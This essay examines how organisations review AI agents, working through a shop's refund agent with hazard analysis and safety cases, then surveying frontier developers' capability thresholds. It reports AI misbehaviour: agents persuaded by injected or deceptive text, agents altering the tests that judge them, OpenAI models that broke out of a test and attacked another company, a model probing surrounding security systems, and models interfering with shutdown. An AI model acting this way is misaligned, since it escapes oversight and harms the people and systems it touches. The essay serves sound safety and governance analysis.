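An agent's user can consent only for herself, but the agent also affects other people. In their 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe an assistant with access to its user's phone conversations and social media, which could publish intimate details about people who never consented. The gym member who lost a place on the waiting list to someone else's booking assistant had not consented either. Asking everyone in advance is rarely possible, so a reviewer can instead ask whether these people would have reason to object, and whether they could find out and undo the result.

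Many people share responsibility for an agent's act. When the refund agent wrongly refuses someone, they include the AI developer who trained the model, the engineer who wrote the harness, the manager who set the rules and the supervisor who sampled the results. Blame often falls on the nearest person, even one who had little control, which the social scientist Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". The supervisor, who sees one decision in eighteen, is an obvious candidate for such blame.

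Baum and colleagues would place responsibility with whoever decides in advance the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand over to a person. The person who makes these decisions owes an explanation to anyone the agent harms, even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

Their account also separates four possible failures. The terms may omit something, the software may express them badly, the agent may not follow them, or nobody may notice from the results that the terms need revision. The day-31 refusal comes from an omission in the terms, so the head of customer service can't blame the model when answering the customer.

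How much discretion to grant the agent is the hardest of the three questions. Baum and colleagues hold that an agent should treat its terms as reasons that allow exceptions, because no list of rules covers every case. A good clerk, for example, makes an exception to a 30-day limit for a late parcel. But an agent that can make exceptions for good reasons can also be persuaded to make them by a well-written lie, which is why the threat model moved rules from the instructions to the payment software.

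The shop can partly avoid this conflict by having software enforce the limits on paying and people decide on exceptions to a refusal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) raises the possibility that people should keep some choices between values for themselves, even if agents become able to make them. One reason is that an agent that can revise its own objectives may be harder to track and interpret.

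### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Some agents may have so much discretion that nobody should build them, as Mitchell and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper. They rank agents by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks a branch of the program. At the third, it picks the tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. The refund agent is at the fourth level, where people still decide which tools exist. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code.

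The paper then considers 14 values, including privacy, safety and equity, drawing on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. More autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but mainly adds risk for privacy, safety and security. Up to the fourth level, developers can block a dangerous action because they control what code the agent can use. An agent that writes its own code can act in ways that nobody foresaw. The paper finds no clear benefit that would justify this risk, and argues for agents that leave people some control.

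Its historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People averted disaster by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports human checks before irreversible acts, but is less relevant to whether an agent may write code for a spreadsheet. The whole analysis relies on reasoning from examples and doesn't measure how harm changes with autonomy.

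The argument also depends on the definition of full autonomy. The paper's scale puts any agent that creates and runs code at the top, which would include the coding agents that businesses now use daily. The text adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a sealed test computer. The narrower definition is easier to defend, but a ban based on it would cover far fewer agents.

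Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion but define a fully autonomous system differently, as one that sets its own objectives without responsible human oversight. An agent that writes code all day towards a goal its owner chose would not be fully autonomous under this definition. They also reject any time limit on their position. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the weaker claim that full autonomy is premature at the present stage of development.

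Some critics point to what full autonomy might achieve, such as faster scientific progress or help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a very capable system could leave people in control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) supports that answer, although it doesn't call for a ban. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, and describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The same model with the same tools can work with the user in any of these roles. This is more useful for a review gate than a general prohibition, because a reviewer can approve an agent for one user role and refuse it for another.

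A more damaging reply is that the control people keep may be ineffective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical because some decisions happen too fast and people tend to trust automated systems too much. Two of the ban's proponents, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, have since argued in a 2026 paper with Samir Passi that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs, as when people approve so many requests that they stop reading them. Their argument draws on decades of research into automation.

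The three conclude that developers must design agents to keep the overseer's attention, and that organisations using them must provide training, breaks and rotation. They also suggest planting errors in an agent's output to test whether overseers still notice. Even so, their evidence weakens the case for partly autonomous agents as the safe alternative. A reviewer who approves an agent because a person will check it should ask how many checks that person makes in an hour.

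### A separate board or part of engineering

Stanford's panel sits outside the teams it reviews. The argument for using outsiders is that they have no deadline to meet, bring knowledge that engineers lack, and can speak for people who aren't present. Making review mandatory also brings in teams that would never volunteer for it.

Cheong and colleagues argue that ethics can't be handled as a separate module. On 1 October 2026 they searched PhilPapers, the main index of academic philosophy, for work on the ethics of AI agents. Of 46 papers published since 2023, they kept 33 that were peer-reviewed, available and relevant. They marked 847 passages and sorted them into 85 topics under eight themes, from responsibility to justice. When they compared these concerns with the work of software teams, they found them in code review, configuration, testing and requirements writing.

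From this Cheong and colleagues derive advice for teams that use coding agents:

- Decide which choices an agent must refer to a person.
- Keep the agent's proposed changes small enough for someone to read.
- Back up written instructions with checks.
- Watch for changes to the tests that judge the agent's work.
- Record who approved what.

Nobody has tried this advice with working teams, and the papers behind it discuss systems such as negotiation chatbots and AI companions, not coding agents. The survey shows that a board that meets only once, before release, would miss a great deal, but it doesn't show that engineers can manage without a board.

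The refund agent needs both. The words "of purchase" in its instructions cause the day-31 refusal, and a board reading a summary of the project would probably never see them. An engineer might well notice them, but has no authority to decide whether the shop should give up the money or whether software may refuse customers at all. An outside reviewer can settle such questions only with the power to withhold approval, which company ethics boards have often lacked.

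### Ethical instructions in configuration files

Some developers already include ethical instructions for agents in their engineering work. Many software projects contain a file called AGENTS.md, with plain-language instructions for coding agents. Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, inspected 25 projects and picked out six examples. One file contained the instruction to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI". Another listed names from different cultures, with instructions to test whether equally qualified people received different results.

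A much larger study, *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026), followed in October. It collected 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 public projects and used two language models to find statements that matched Australia's eight AI ethics principles. It found such statements in 39.4% of files and 61.5% of projects.

| Principle | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% |
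| Transparency | 16.0% |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% |
| Fairness | 5.6% |
| Contestability | 1.2% |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% |

The totals are generous because the study counts any instruction that fits a principle, whatever the reason for it. For example, it counts keeping passwords out of published code as ethics, though most developers would call it ordinary good practice.

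The researchers also read 702 samples closely and found that the instructions mostly protect people who work on the software. About 57% mention developers, maintainers or other contributors, while only 20% mention end users or society. The 93 files on fairness dealt with translation, disability access and plain language, and none addressed discrimination. Of 95 files on accountability, 57 required the agent to get approval before acting, but only 15 called for a person to review the output. If the shop's developers wrote the refund agent's ethical rules alone, they might well protect the supervisor's time and overlook the customer.

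No one knows whether agents obey these instructions, either. All three studies leave that question open, and because they share several authors, they don't independently confirm one another. There is good reason to doubt that agents obey, since a prompt injection can override an instruction and many instructions are too vague to break. For example, telling an agent to follow all ethical guidelines doesn't specify any action to take or avoid, so a reviewer has nothing to test.

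A check has a condition that can fail, runs outside the model and can stop the action. Developers can build one with a permission setting or a hook, which is a script that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work. For example, a hook can scan every change for passwords before the agent saves it. Settings, hooks and tool connections make up only 1.4% of the files in which Gao and colleagues found ethical content, although their method may have missed rules that developers wrote as code.

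For the refund agent, "tell customers that an AI decided" is an instruction. It becomes a check if the email software automatically adds the disclosure and the link to staff, and blocks any refusal that cites the 30-day rule when fewer than 30 days have passed since delivery.

"Pass unclear cases to staff" is harder to convert, because the model has to recognise that a case is unclear. Testers can give the agent 100 cases that experienced staff found unclear and count how many it passes on. The shop would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

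## Hazard analysis and safety cases from safety-critical engineering

Such checks and tests cover one action at a time, while safety engineers look mainly at how actions, rules and people combine. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental firm in Washington State that installed an anti-theft device to disable any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived, even though nobody had attacked anything and no part had broken.

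On this view, the worst agent failures will follow the same pattern. An agent's tools can each work correctly while the combination does damage. Nobody can list the right output for every email a model might read, so it is often unclear whether the model has failed. A supervisor who learns of a problem a week late also contributes to the loss without breaking any rule. An analyst who starts with attackers, or with parts that might break, can miss all of this. Safety engineers start with the losses people refuse to accept and work backwards to anything that could cause them.

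*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but its email to the user's colleagues reveals the reason. STRIDE has a category for leaks, but an analyst looking for a data thief has little reason to think of a colleague who only received an email.

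It is easier to show that accidental failures happen than that they are the worst ones, because only an attacker deliberately looks for the most damaging path through a system. The main argument for safety engineering is therefore that its methods find hazards that a list of threats leaves out.

### Two older methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a bottom-up method in which the analyst lists each component, the ways it could fail and the effect of each failure on the whole system. The Institute for Manufacturing's *FMEA (Failure Modes and Effects Analysis)*, a guide from the University of Cambridge, also tells teams to ask how each failure would affect different stakeholders. According to ASEMS's *FMEA/FMECA*, safety guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence, one analyst can do the work alone, and the method identifies equipment whose failure alone would be critical. For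 the refund agent, one entry might be that the order tool stops responding and the agent guesses the purchase date. FMEA assumes that accidents start with a failure, and that a component behaves the same way alone as it does in the system. A model that writes a polite but mistaken refusal is running normally, so the mistake is hard to list as a component failure.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what each part of a process is supposed to do. The chemical company ICI developed it in the early 1960s, and its use spread after the Flixborough disaster killed 28 people, according to ASEMS's *HAZOP*. A team of specialists goes through a full description of the process, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow to identify possible deviations. In an example about refuelling a ship at sea, the team uses "no flow" to identify a closed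 valve and a pump that runs dry and may leak, and recommends an automatic cut-out. It uses "reverse flow" to identify fuel that siphons back when the crew disconnects the hose. A team could try "no refund" and "more refund" on the shop's agent. But HAZOP assumes that the intended design is safe and harm comes from departing from it. In the case of the customer whose parcel arrived on day 31, there was no deviation to find, because the agent did exactly what the shop intended.

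Safety engineers have noticed this gap themselves. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) report in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that the spread of autonomous functions, especially in cars, has led engineers to examine whether a system is safe when it works as intended, which they used to take for granted. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered FMEA and HAZOP for coding agents inside an AI company. They set both aside because they judged FMEA poorly suited to risks that arise between components and HAZOP too dependent on well-defined steps with a clear design intent.

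### STPA on the refund agent

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. People and software give commands to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when a command is wrong, missing or late, or when nobody carries it out. The analysis below applies this four-stage method to the refund agent, with the threat model's mitigations already in place.

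In the first stage, the analyst asks what each group of people values and turns each value into a loss. The next step is to name the hazards, as states of the whole system, that could lead to those losses. For the shop, they might be:

- **The shop loses money:** it has paid refunds that it does not owe.
- **A customer loses money:** a valid claim is still unpaid after ten days.
- **A customer loses privacy:** a reply contains another customer's details.
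- **Someone gets hurt:** the shop is still selling a product that customers have reported as dangerous.

"The model misreads an email" is one possible cause of a hazard, so it doesn't belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards and inverting each one to get a constraint. Here, the constraint is that the shop must pay valid claims within ten days. A further constraint is that if the shop fails to do so, somebody must notice the unpaid claim and pay it.

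In the second stage, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. From top to bottom, the shop's would contain:

- The head of customer service, who sets the refund rules and hears about complaints.
- The supervisor, who reads 50 of the agent's decisions a week.
- Staff, who decide the cases that the agent refers and release refunds above the daily limit.
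- The agent, which issues refunds, refuses them or refers cases to staff. It receives emails, order records, its own notes and replies from the payment software.
- The payment software, which sends refunds to the payment provider and learns whether the provider has accepted them.

The AI developer stands to one side. It can change the model but receives no information about the shop's refunds.

Drawing the diagram already shows that the supervisor receives information but has no command to give, because the specification doesn't let her pause the agent. Leveson and Thomas mention this kind of gap, in which feedback goes to someone who can't act on it.

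In the third stage, the analyst looks for situations in which each command would be unsafe. This can happen in four ways: the controller may fail to give the command, give it when it shouldn't, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it going for too long or too short a time. The analyst has to specify the situation because a command that was always unsafe would never be in the design.

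| | "Issue refund" | "Refer to a person" |
|---|---|---|
| **Not given** | A customer reports a second broken item from an order that the agent has already refunded in part | Several customers report the same dangerous fault, and each claim is clear enough to pay |
| **Wrongly given** | The agent refunds a whole $90 order when one $15 item is broken | The agent refers so many routine claims that staff cannot read them all |
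| **Wrong time or order** | The agent refunds a "missing" parcel that is still on its way | The agent refers the case after refusing it, when the customer has thrown the item away |
| **Wrong duration** | Does not apply, because a refund is a single act | The case stays open for weeks because larger claims keep going ahead of it |

Two of these entries come from the shop's own security measures. The block on second refunds also stops a customer with two broken plates from getting a refund for the second, and the rule that puts the largest claims first can leave a $12 claim waiting indefinitely.

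Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record an unsafe command even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. The analysts then turn each entry into a requirement. For example, when the agent receives a report of danger, it must refer the report to a person, even if it also pays the claim.

### Two losses without an attacker

In the fourth stage, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why a safe one might have no effect. A controller may break down, follow a poor rule, receive a bad command from above, or have an inaccurate model of the situation. The inaccurate model is often the most useful cause to examine, because it leads the analyst to missing information.

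Suppose that eight customers in one week report smoke from the same model of kettle. All eight claims are valid, so the agent pays them and refers none. The pattern doesn't appear in its notes, because their fixed fields hold no text from emails. The supervisor reads 50 of about 910 decisions that week, so she has roughly a 36% chance of seeing at least one of the eight and a 7% chance of seeing two or more. The shop keeps selling the kettle until one starts a fire, whereas a clerk who had read all eight emails would probably have told someone about the smoke.

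The shop could fix this by adding a yes-or-no danger field to the notes and having the order software count each product's refunds and alert a person when refunds rise. Both changes keep customers' text out of the agent's memory.

In the other scenario, a correct command has no effect. A customer has closed the card she paid with. The agent issues a $35 refund, the payment provider accepts it, and the payment software marks the order as refunded. Two days later her bank sends the money back to the shop, but no message about this reaches the agent. When she writes again, the agent sees that the order was already refunded, and the payment software would block a second refund anyway, so she can't get her money from the agent. The remedy is for a returned payment to reopen the case and send it to staff.

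STRIDE's six categories would not lead an analyst to either scenario. A threat-modelling team might still think of them from experience, especially if it included someone from customer service.

STPA has the opposite weakness. Leveson and Thomas address security by asking, for each cause, whether an adversary could produce it. That question is useful, but an analyst can't learn from it how attacks on agents work, so the shop would still need a catalogue of attacks.

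Doshi and colleagues add a step that turns the results into rules for software to enforce. For their calendar agent, one rule keeps an event's details from anyone who isn't attending, and another requires an email to every attendee after each change. They built a formal model of the agent and had a program search its possible sequences of actions, up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings. They chose a narrow agent because nobody can state precise safety requirements for one that may do almost anything. The same limit applies to STPA, which suits the refund agent better than a general assistant with access to a whole computer.

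### The safety case

Hazard analysis produces a list of problems and requirements. A reviewer at a gate also needs to know whether the team has done enough to address them. Safety engineers answer that question with a structured argument called a safety case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three usual elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, the evidence consists of facts such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. Large claims are split into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test.

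A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a recent method associated with Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The team writes them down beside the claims so that others can challenge the reasoning. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper on Chinese safety terminology, gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim that every hazard they identified has a mitigation. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could alter how the car perceives the road, which would defeat the claim. Reviewers who consider only accidents might never raise this defeater.

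*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) shows how to build a safety case from an STPA. The top claim breaks down into one claim for each loss, then one for each hazard, unsafe command and loss scenario, with each branch ending in evidence that a mitigation works.

The top claim in the refund agent's safety case might be that the agent is safe enough to decide refunds of up to $100 at this shop, using one fixed version of the model. The argument is that the four hazards cover the losses that matter and that the shop controls each hazard.

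| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds that the shop does not owe cannot exceed $5,000 a day unless staff release them | In tests, the payment software stops at $5,000 however many refunds the agent requests | Busy staff release the rest without reading |
| Customers with valid claims get their money within ten days | The agent pays all of 300 past claims that staff had found valid; returned payments reopen the case | Few of the past claims are in broken English |
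| No reply contains another customer's details | In tests with hostile emails, the order tool opens only the sender's orders | Someone has taken over a customer's email account |
| A person learns of a dangerous product within a day of the third report | Testers report a smoking kettle in three different ways, and the alert arrives each time | Customers describe the danger in words that the testers did not try |

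Writing the case down also shows how strong each piece of evidence is. If the agent makes no mistakes on 300 valid claims, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At the shop's volume, that would be about one wrongly refused customer a day. The calculation also assumes that future claims will resemble past ones, and the defeater in that row is a reason to doubt this.

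The team can answer a defeater with more evidence, or change the design so that the defeater no longer applies. Otherwise someone must accept it as a remaining risk. The supervisor could test the first defeater by slipping false claims into the release queue and counting how many the staff approve. The shop might accept the third, since it can't protect its customers' email accounts.

At the design gate, the case would contain claims, known defeaters and a plan for gathering evidence. Before release, the reviewer would try to defeat each claim and would not pass the agent while any serious defeater remained unanswered. Test reports alone are much less useful, because the reviewer can't tell from them what the tests are supposed to prove. McDermid and colleagues report that in many industries the safety case starts early and grows with the design. Developers do much of the analysis, and reviewers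 are more independent for systems that could do more harm.

The safety case also helps engineers decide what to retest when the system changes. If the shop moves to a new version of the model, the parts of the case about valid claims and dangerous products need fresh tests, because both depend on how the model reads emails. The parts about the daily limit and customers' details mostly still hold, because they depend on the payment software and the order tool. Zhao credits Bloomfield and Rushby with the underlying principle that engineers should trust the AI component as little as possible and rely on simpler parts that they can reason about.

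Lee and colleagues argue that AI is still hard to fit into the traditional safety case. An aircraft's designers specify what it will do before they build it, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Many of a model's tasks have no agreed right answer, so the safety case makes a comparative claim, for example that the agent makes no more mistakes than staff did. That claim is weak if nobody counted the staff's mistakes. The model's supplier may also change it without notice, so the shop's top claim specifies a fixed version.

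### Hazard analysis at AI developers

A safety case can cover only the hazards that its writers thought of, so the way they looked for hazards matters. Mylius examined how companies building the most advanced models identified hazards. The safety frameworks of several developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, mention workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but he found no systematic method. Without one, he argues, a developer can't be confident that its safety case covers every important hazard.

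He then applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case and concluded that the method can uncover causes that an unstructured discussion may miss, particularly where technical and human weaknesses combine or commercial pressure delays a decision. STPA also traces each cause to a loss, so a team can see which parts of the safety case to revise after a change. He recommends using it alongside capability thresholds and model tests, and says that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

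The evidence for the first conclusion is thin. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius didn't compare STPA with a workshop on the same system. He suggests having one or two people apply STPA to a real system, record the resources used, and compare the results with what the company had found using its current methods.

An analysis that Carlucci and colleagues published in June 2026 suggests that his finding about the frameworks still held. They combined developers' safety frameworks, including Anthropic's February version, with related reports and laws into a description of one typical company, then looked for gaps. Four important tasks had no named person or team: maintaining access policies, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. No role had authority to narrow a model's use, although one had authority to widen it. The refund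 agent's supervisor has the same problem on a small scale.

Carlucci and colleagues still recommended that developers apply system-level hazard analysis to the agents they use internally. They did not survey which hazard methods each developer uses, and a company may use STPA without disclosing it. Their study therefore supports Mylius's finding only indirectly, and only up to June 2026.

### Labour, ranking and the analyst's diagram

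The most practical objection to these methods is that they take a lot of work. ASEMS warns that HAZOP needs many specialists and lengthy records, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as labour-intensive. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA has needed far fewer resources than older methods while finding everything they found and more, but they are assessing their own method. Mylius argues that a team can begin with a single loss and reuse much of the analysis later, and he cites a trial at Google that needed only two part-time engineers. The objection is weak for a small agent such as the refund agent, whose control structure has about ten commands and so gives about 40 boxes to consider, many of them empty.

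Language models can do some of the work of hazard analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had one model propose loss scenarios and a second instance group them. They caution that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool that helps with hazard analysis. The hazards included a report emailed while errors remain unresolved, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. If a team uses such a tool at a review gate, the tool also needs review.

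Another objection is that STPA produces long lists without probabilities. It is a worst-case method, so it lists the smoking kettle alongside the wrongly refunded vase. Each entry traces back to a loss, so a team can at least rank entries by how bad that loss would be. Mylius adds that there is too little data on advanced AI for meaningful probabilities. For this reason, Carlucci and colleagues left the ranking of their findings to developers with access to incident records.

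That reply is reasonable for events that have never happened, but it leaves a reviewer at an AI developer with a long list of hazards and no way to decide which of the equally severe ones to fix first. The shop is better off because it handles 150 refund requests a day and could soon estimate how often banks return a payment.

The hardest objection to answer is that the results depend on the analyst's diagram. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command provably complete, but this claim covers only the commands in the diagram. An analyst who had left injury off the list of losses would probably have missed the kettle hazard.

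Defenders answer that every expert method depends on judgement, and that STPA at least records it where others can check it. A colleague can notice from the list of losses that injury is missing, which is hard to do with an unrecorded workshop discussion. The record makes errors easier to find if someone outside the original team reads it, and for the shop that reader should be someone who has answered customers' emails.

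Even a correct diagram becomes less accurate as people change how they work. Carlucci and colleagues studied this with a separate technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which traces how ordinary variations in work can combine. In the company they modelled, exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and reviewers have more code to check in the same hours. Each adjustment is sensible, but all of them reduce the margin of safety. Carlucci and colleagues derived this pattern from public documents and have not confirmed that it occurs in practice.

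The shop could drift in the same way if it raised the daily limit for Christmas and never lowered it, or cut the supervisor's sample after a quiet spring. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking figures that would reveal these changes, such as the number and age of exceptions and the time it takes someone to act on an alert. The head of customer service could review these figures every quarter alongside the safety case.

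## Capability thresholds at AI developers and the duties laws impose

The refund agent's safety case covers one version of a model doing one job at one shop. The model's developer can't write a case like that, because it sells the same model to many businesses and doesn't know what they will build. But before anyone has chosen a use, the developer can test the model's capabilities, such as whether it could break into a well-defended network or help a novice make a biological weapon. A capability threshold turns such tests into a review gate, because the developer has promised in advance how it will respond to the results.

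Much of the appeal of capability thresholds is that a company can set them before it has built the model. If it waits until it sees the model to decide what counts as too dangerous, it already has a launch date and rivals to consider. A promise published a year earlier is harder to get around because employees, journalists and regulators can compare the company's conduct with the text. Capability tests also cover the months before release, when the model works inside the company and customers cannot review anything.

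Customers depend on these tests more than they may realise. The refund agent's threat model relies on payment software that enforces its limits whatever the AI model outputs. That works only if the AI model can't break into the software, and a shop has no good way to test whether it can.

Developers set the thresholds very high, though. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model far below every threshold could still refuse the customer whose parcel arrived on day 31.

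### OpenAI's framework, step by step

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts 20 companies that have promised a framework and 12 that have published one. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of the more explicit, and its rules on cyberattacks show how the parts of a framework work together.

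OpenAI first chooses which AI capabilities to track. To qualify, a capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to severe harm. The harm must also be one that older tools could not have produced, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Political persuasion does not qualify, so OpenAI handles it under other policies.

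Staff then write a threat model for each area, describing how an ability could lead to severe harm. This is much broader than the shop's list of attacks on one agent. For cyberattacks, the main concern is that a model could do the skilled work that now limits how many attacks criminals can carry out.

The threat model leads to two thresholds. A model rated High can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. A model rated Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

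To judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it set beforehand. If the results are unclear, it can add "deep dives", such as attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get past the refusals, and gives it the best available tools. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, since someone may later find a way to get more out of the same model.

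A High rating requires OpenAI to protect the model from theft and have defences against misuse before releasing it outside the company. For large-scale internal use, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, in which the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. The group only advises; company leaders decide whether to launch, and a board committee oversees their decision. The staffing of this work is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness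 team*).

The promise also has an exception that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so adds no meaningful risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the company's first model to be rated High for cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out the misalignment safeguards this rating required. OpenAI replied that the rating required them only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated.

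The disagreement is about how to read two adjacent columns in the High row of a table, one describing risks and the other listing safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears only in the risks column, in a sentence about models that could get around OpenAI's own monitoring. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, without any condition.

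The critics read the safeguards column literally. OpenAI can answer that each safeguard responds to a risk, and that a model unable to work alone for long doesn't pose the risk this safeguard addresses. A second table gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as the response to long-range autonomy in a model rated High. But the critics' reading of the main table is more natural, because a drafter who wanted a condition could easily have put it beside the duty.

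OpenAI's reading also makes the duty depend on long-range autonomy, which the company had no fixed way to assess. Its framework lists long-range autonomy only as a "research category", with a definition but no threshold. OpenAI, which wanted to use the model, therefore decided whether the condition applied without having committed to a score in advance.

A better clause would state the test, the score and the consequence together, and would require the safeguard whenever the test was missing or unclear. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, that it has already treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

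The wording of the higher threshold caused a similar argument in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked another company. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that, on a plain reading, the models had reached Critical. But he noted that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough to count.

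### The first Critical model and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cyber abilities. Eleven days later it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the change as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023.

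One reason for the rewrite was that serious risks had appeared well before release. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run and required stricter isolation for risky work. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI formally rated the model Critical and, in the same statement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI had delayed valuable work, which is some evidence that the framework mattered. But the halt it had promised at Critical had no visible beginning or end, because OpenAI announced the rating and the clearance together and had continued smaller-scale work in the meantime.

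OpenAI offered evidence for the clearance. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the July attack, run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. The framework contained no figures to compare these results with, so an outsider could not have worked out in July what refusal rate a Critical model would need for clearance.

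The new framework had still not appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, offers early guidelines that would require developers to document safety before continuing any major training run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In the meantime, it has added at least one requirement, an alignment evaluation before it uses Astra more widely inside the company.

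### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has moved further from fixed promises. Its first policy set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of ability. Version 3.0, from February 2026, gave the company much more room for judgement. GovAI concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints was better than commitments the company wouldn't keep. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

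Both can be right, and together they weaken the argument that an advance promise is hard to bend, because a company can rewrite the promise instead. Anthropic lists three new versions between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Publication at least makes each change visible, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies so readers can compare the wording.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, centres on regular published assessments called Risk Reports. The August *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic also judges in the report that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from the company's own use. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, can request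 an external review of these reports and must approve the reviewers.

Google DeepMind still uses capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The third version of its framework, announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), added coverage of models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. It also extended safety case reviews beyond external launches to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

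| Company | Agents and autonomy | Internal use | Effect of reaching a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thresholds for AI that improves AI; long-range autonomy has no threshold | Misalignment safeguards at High for cyberattacks; for Astra, an alignment evaluation before wider use | Safeguards before release at High; a halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies adequate ones |
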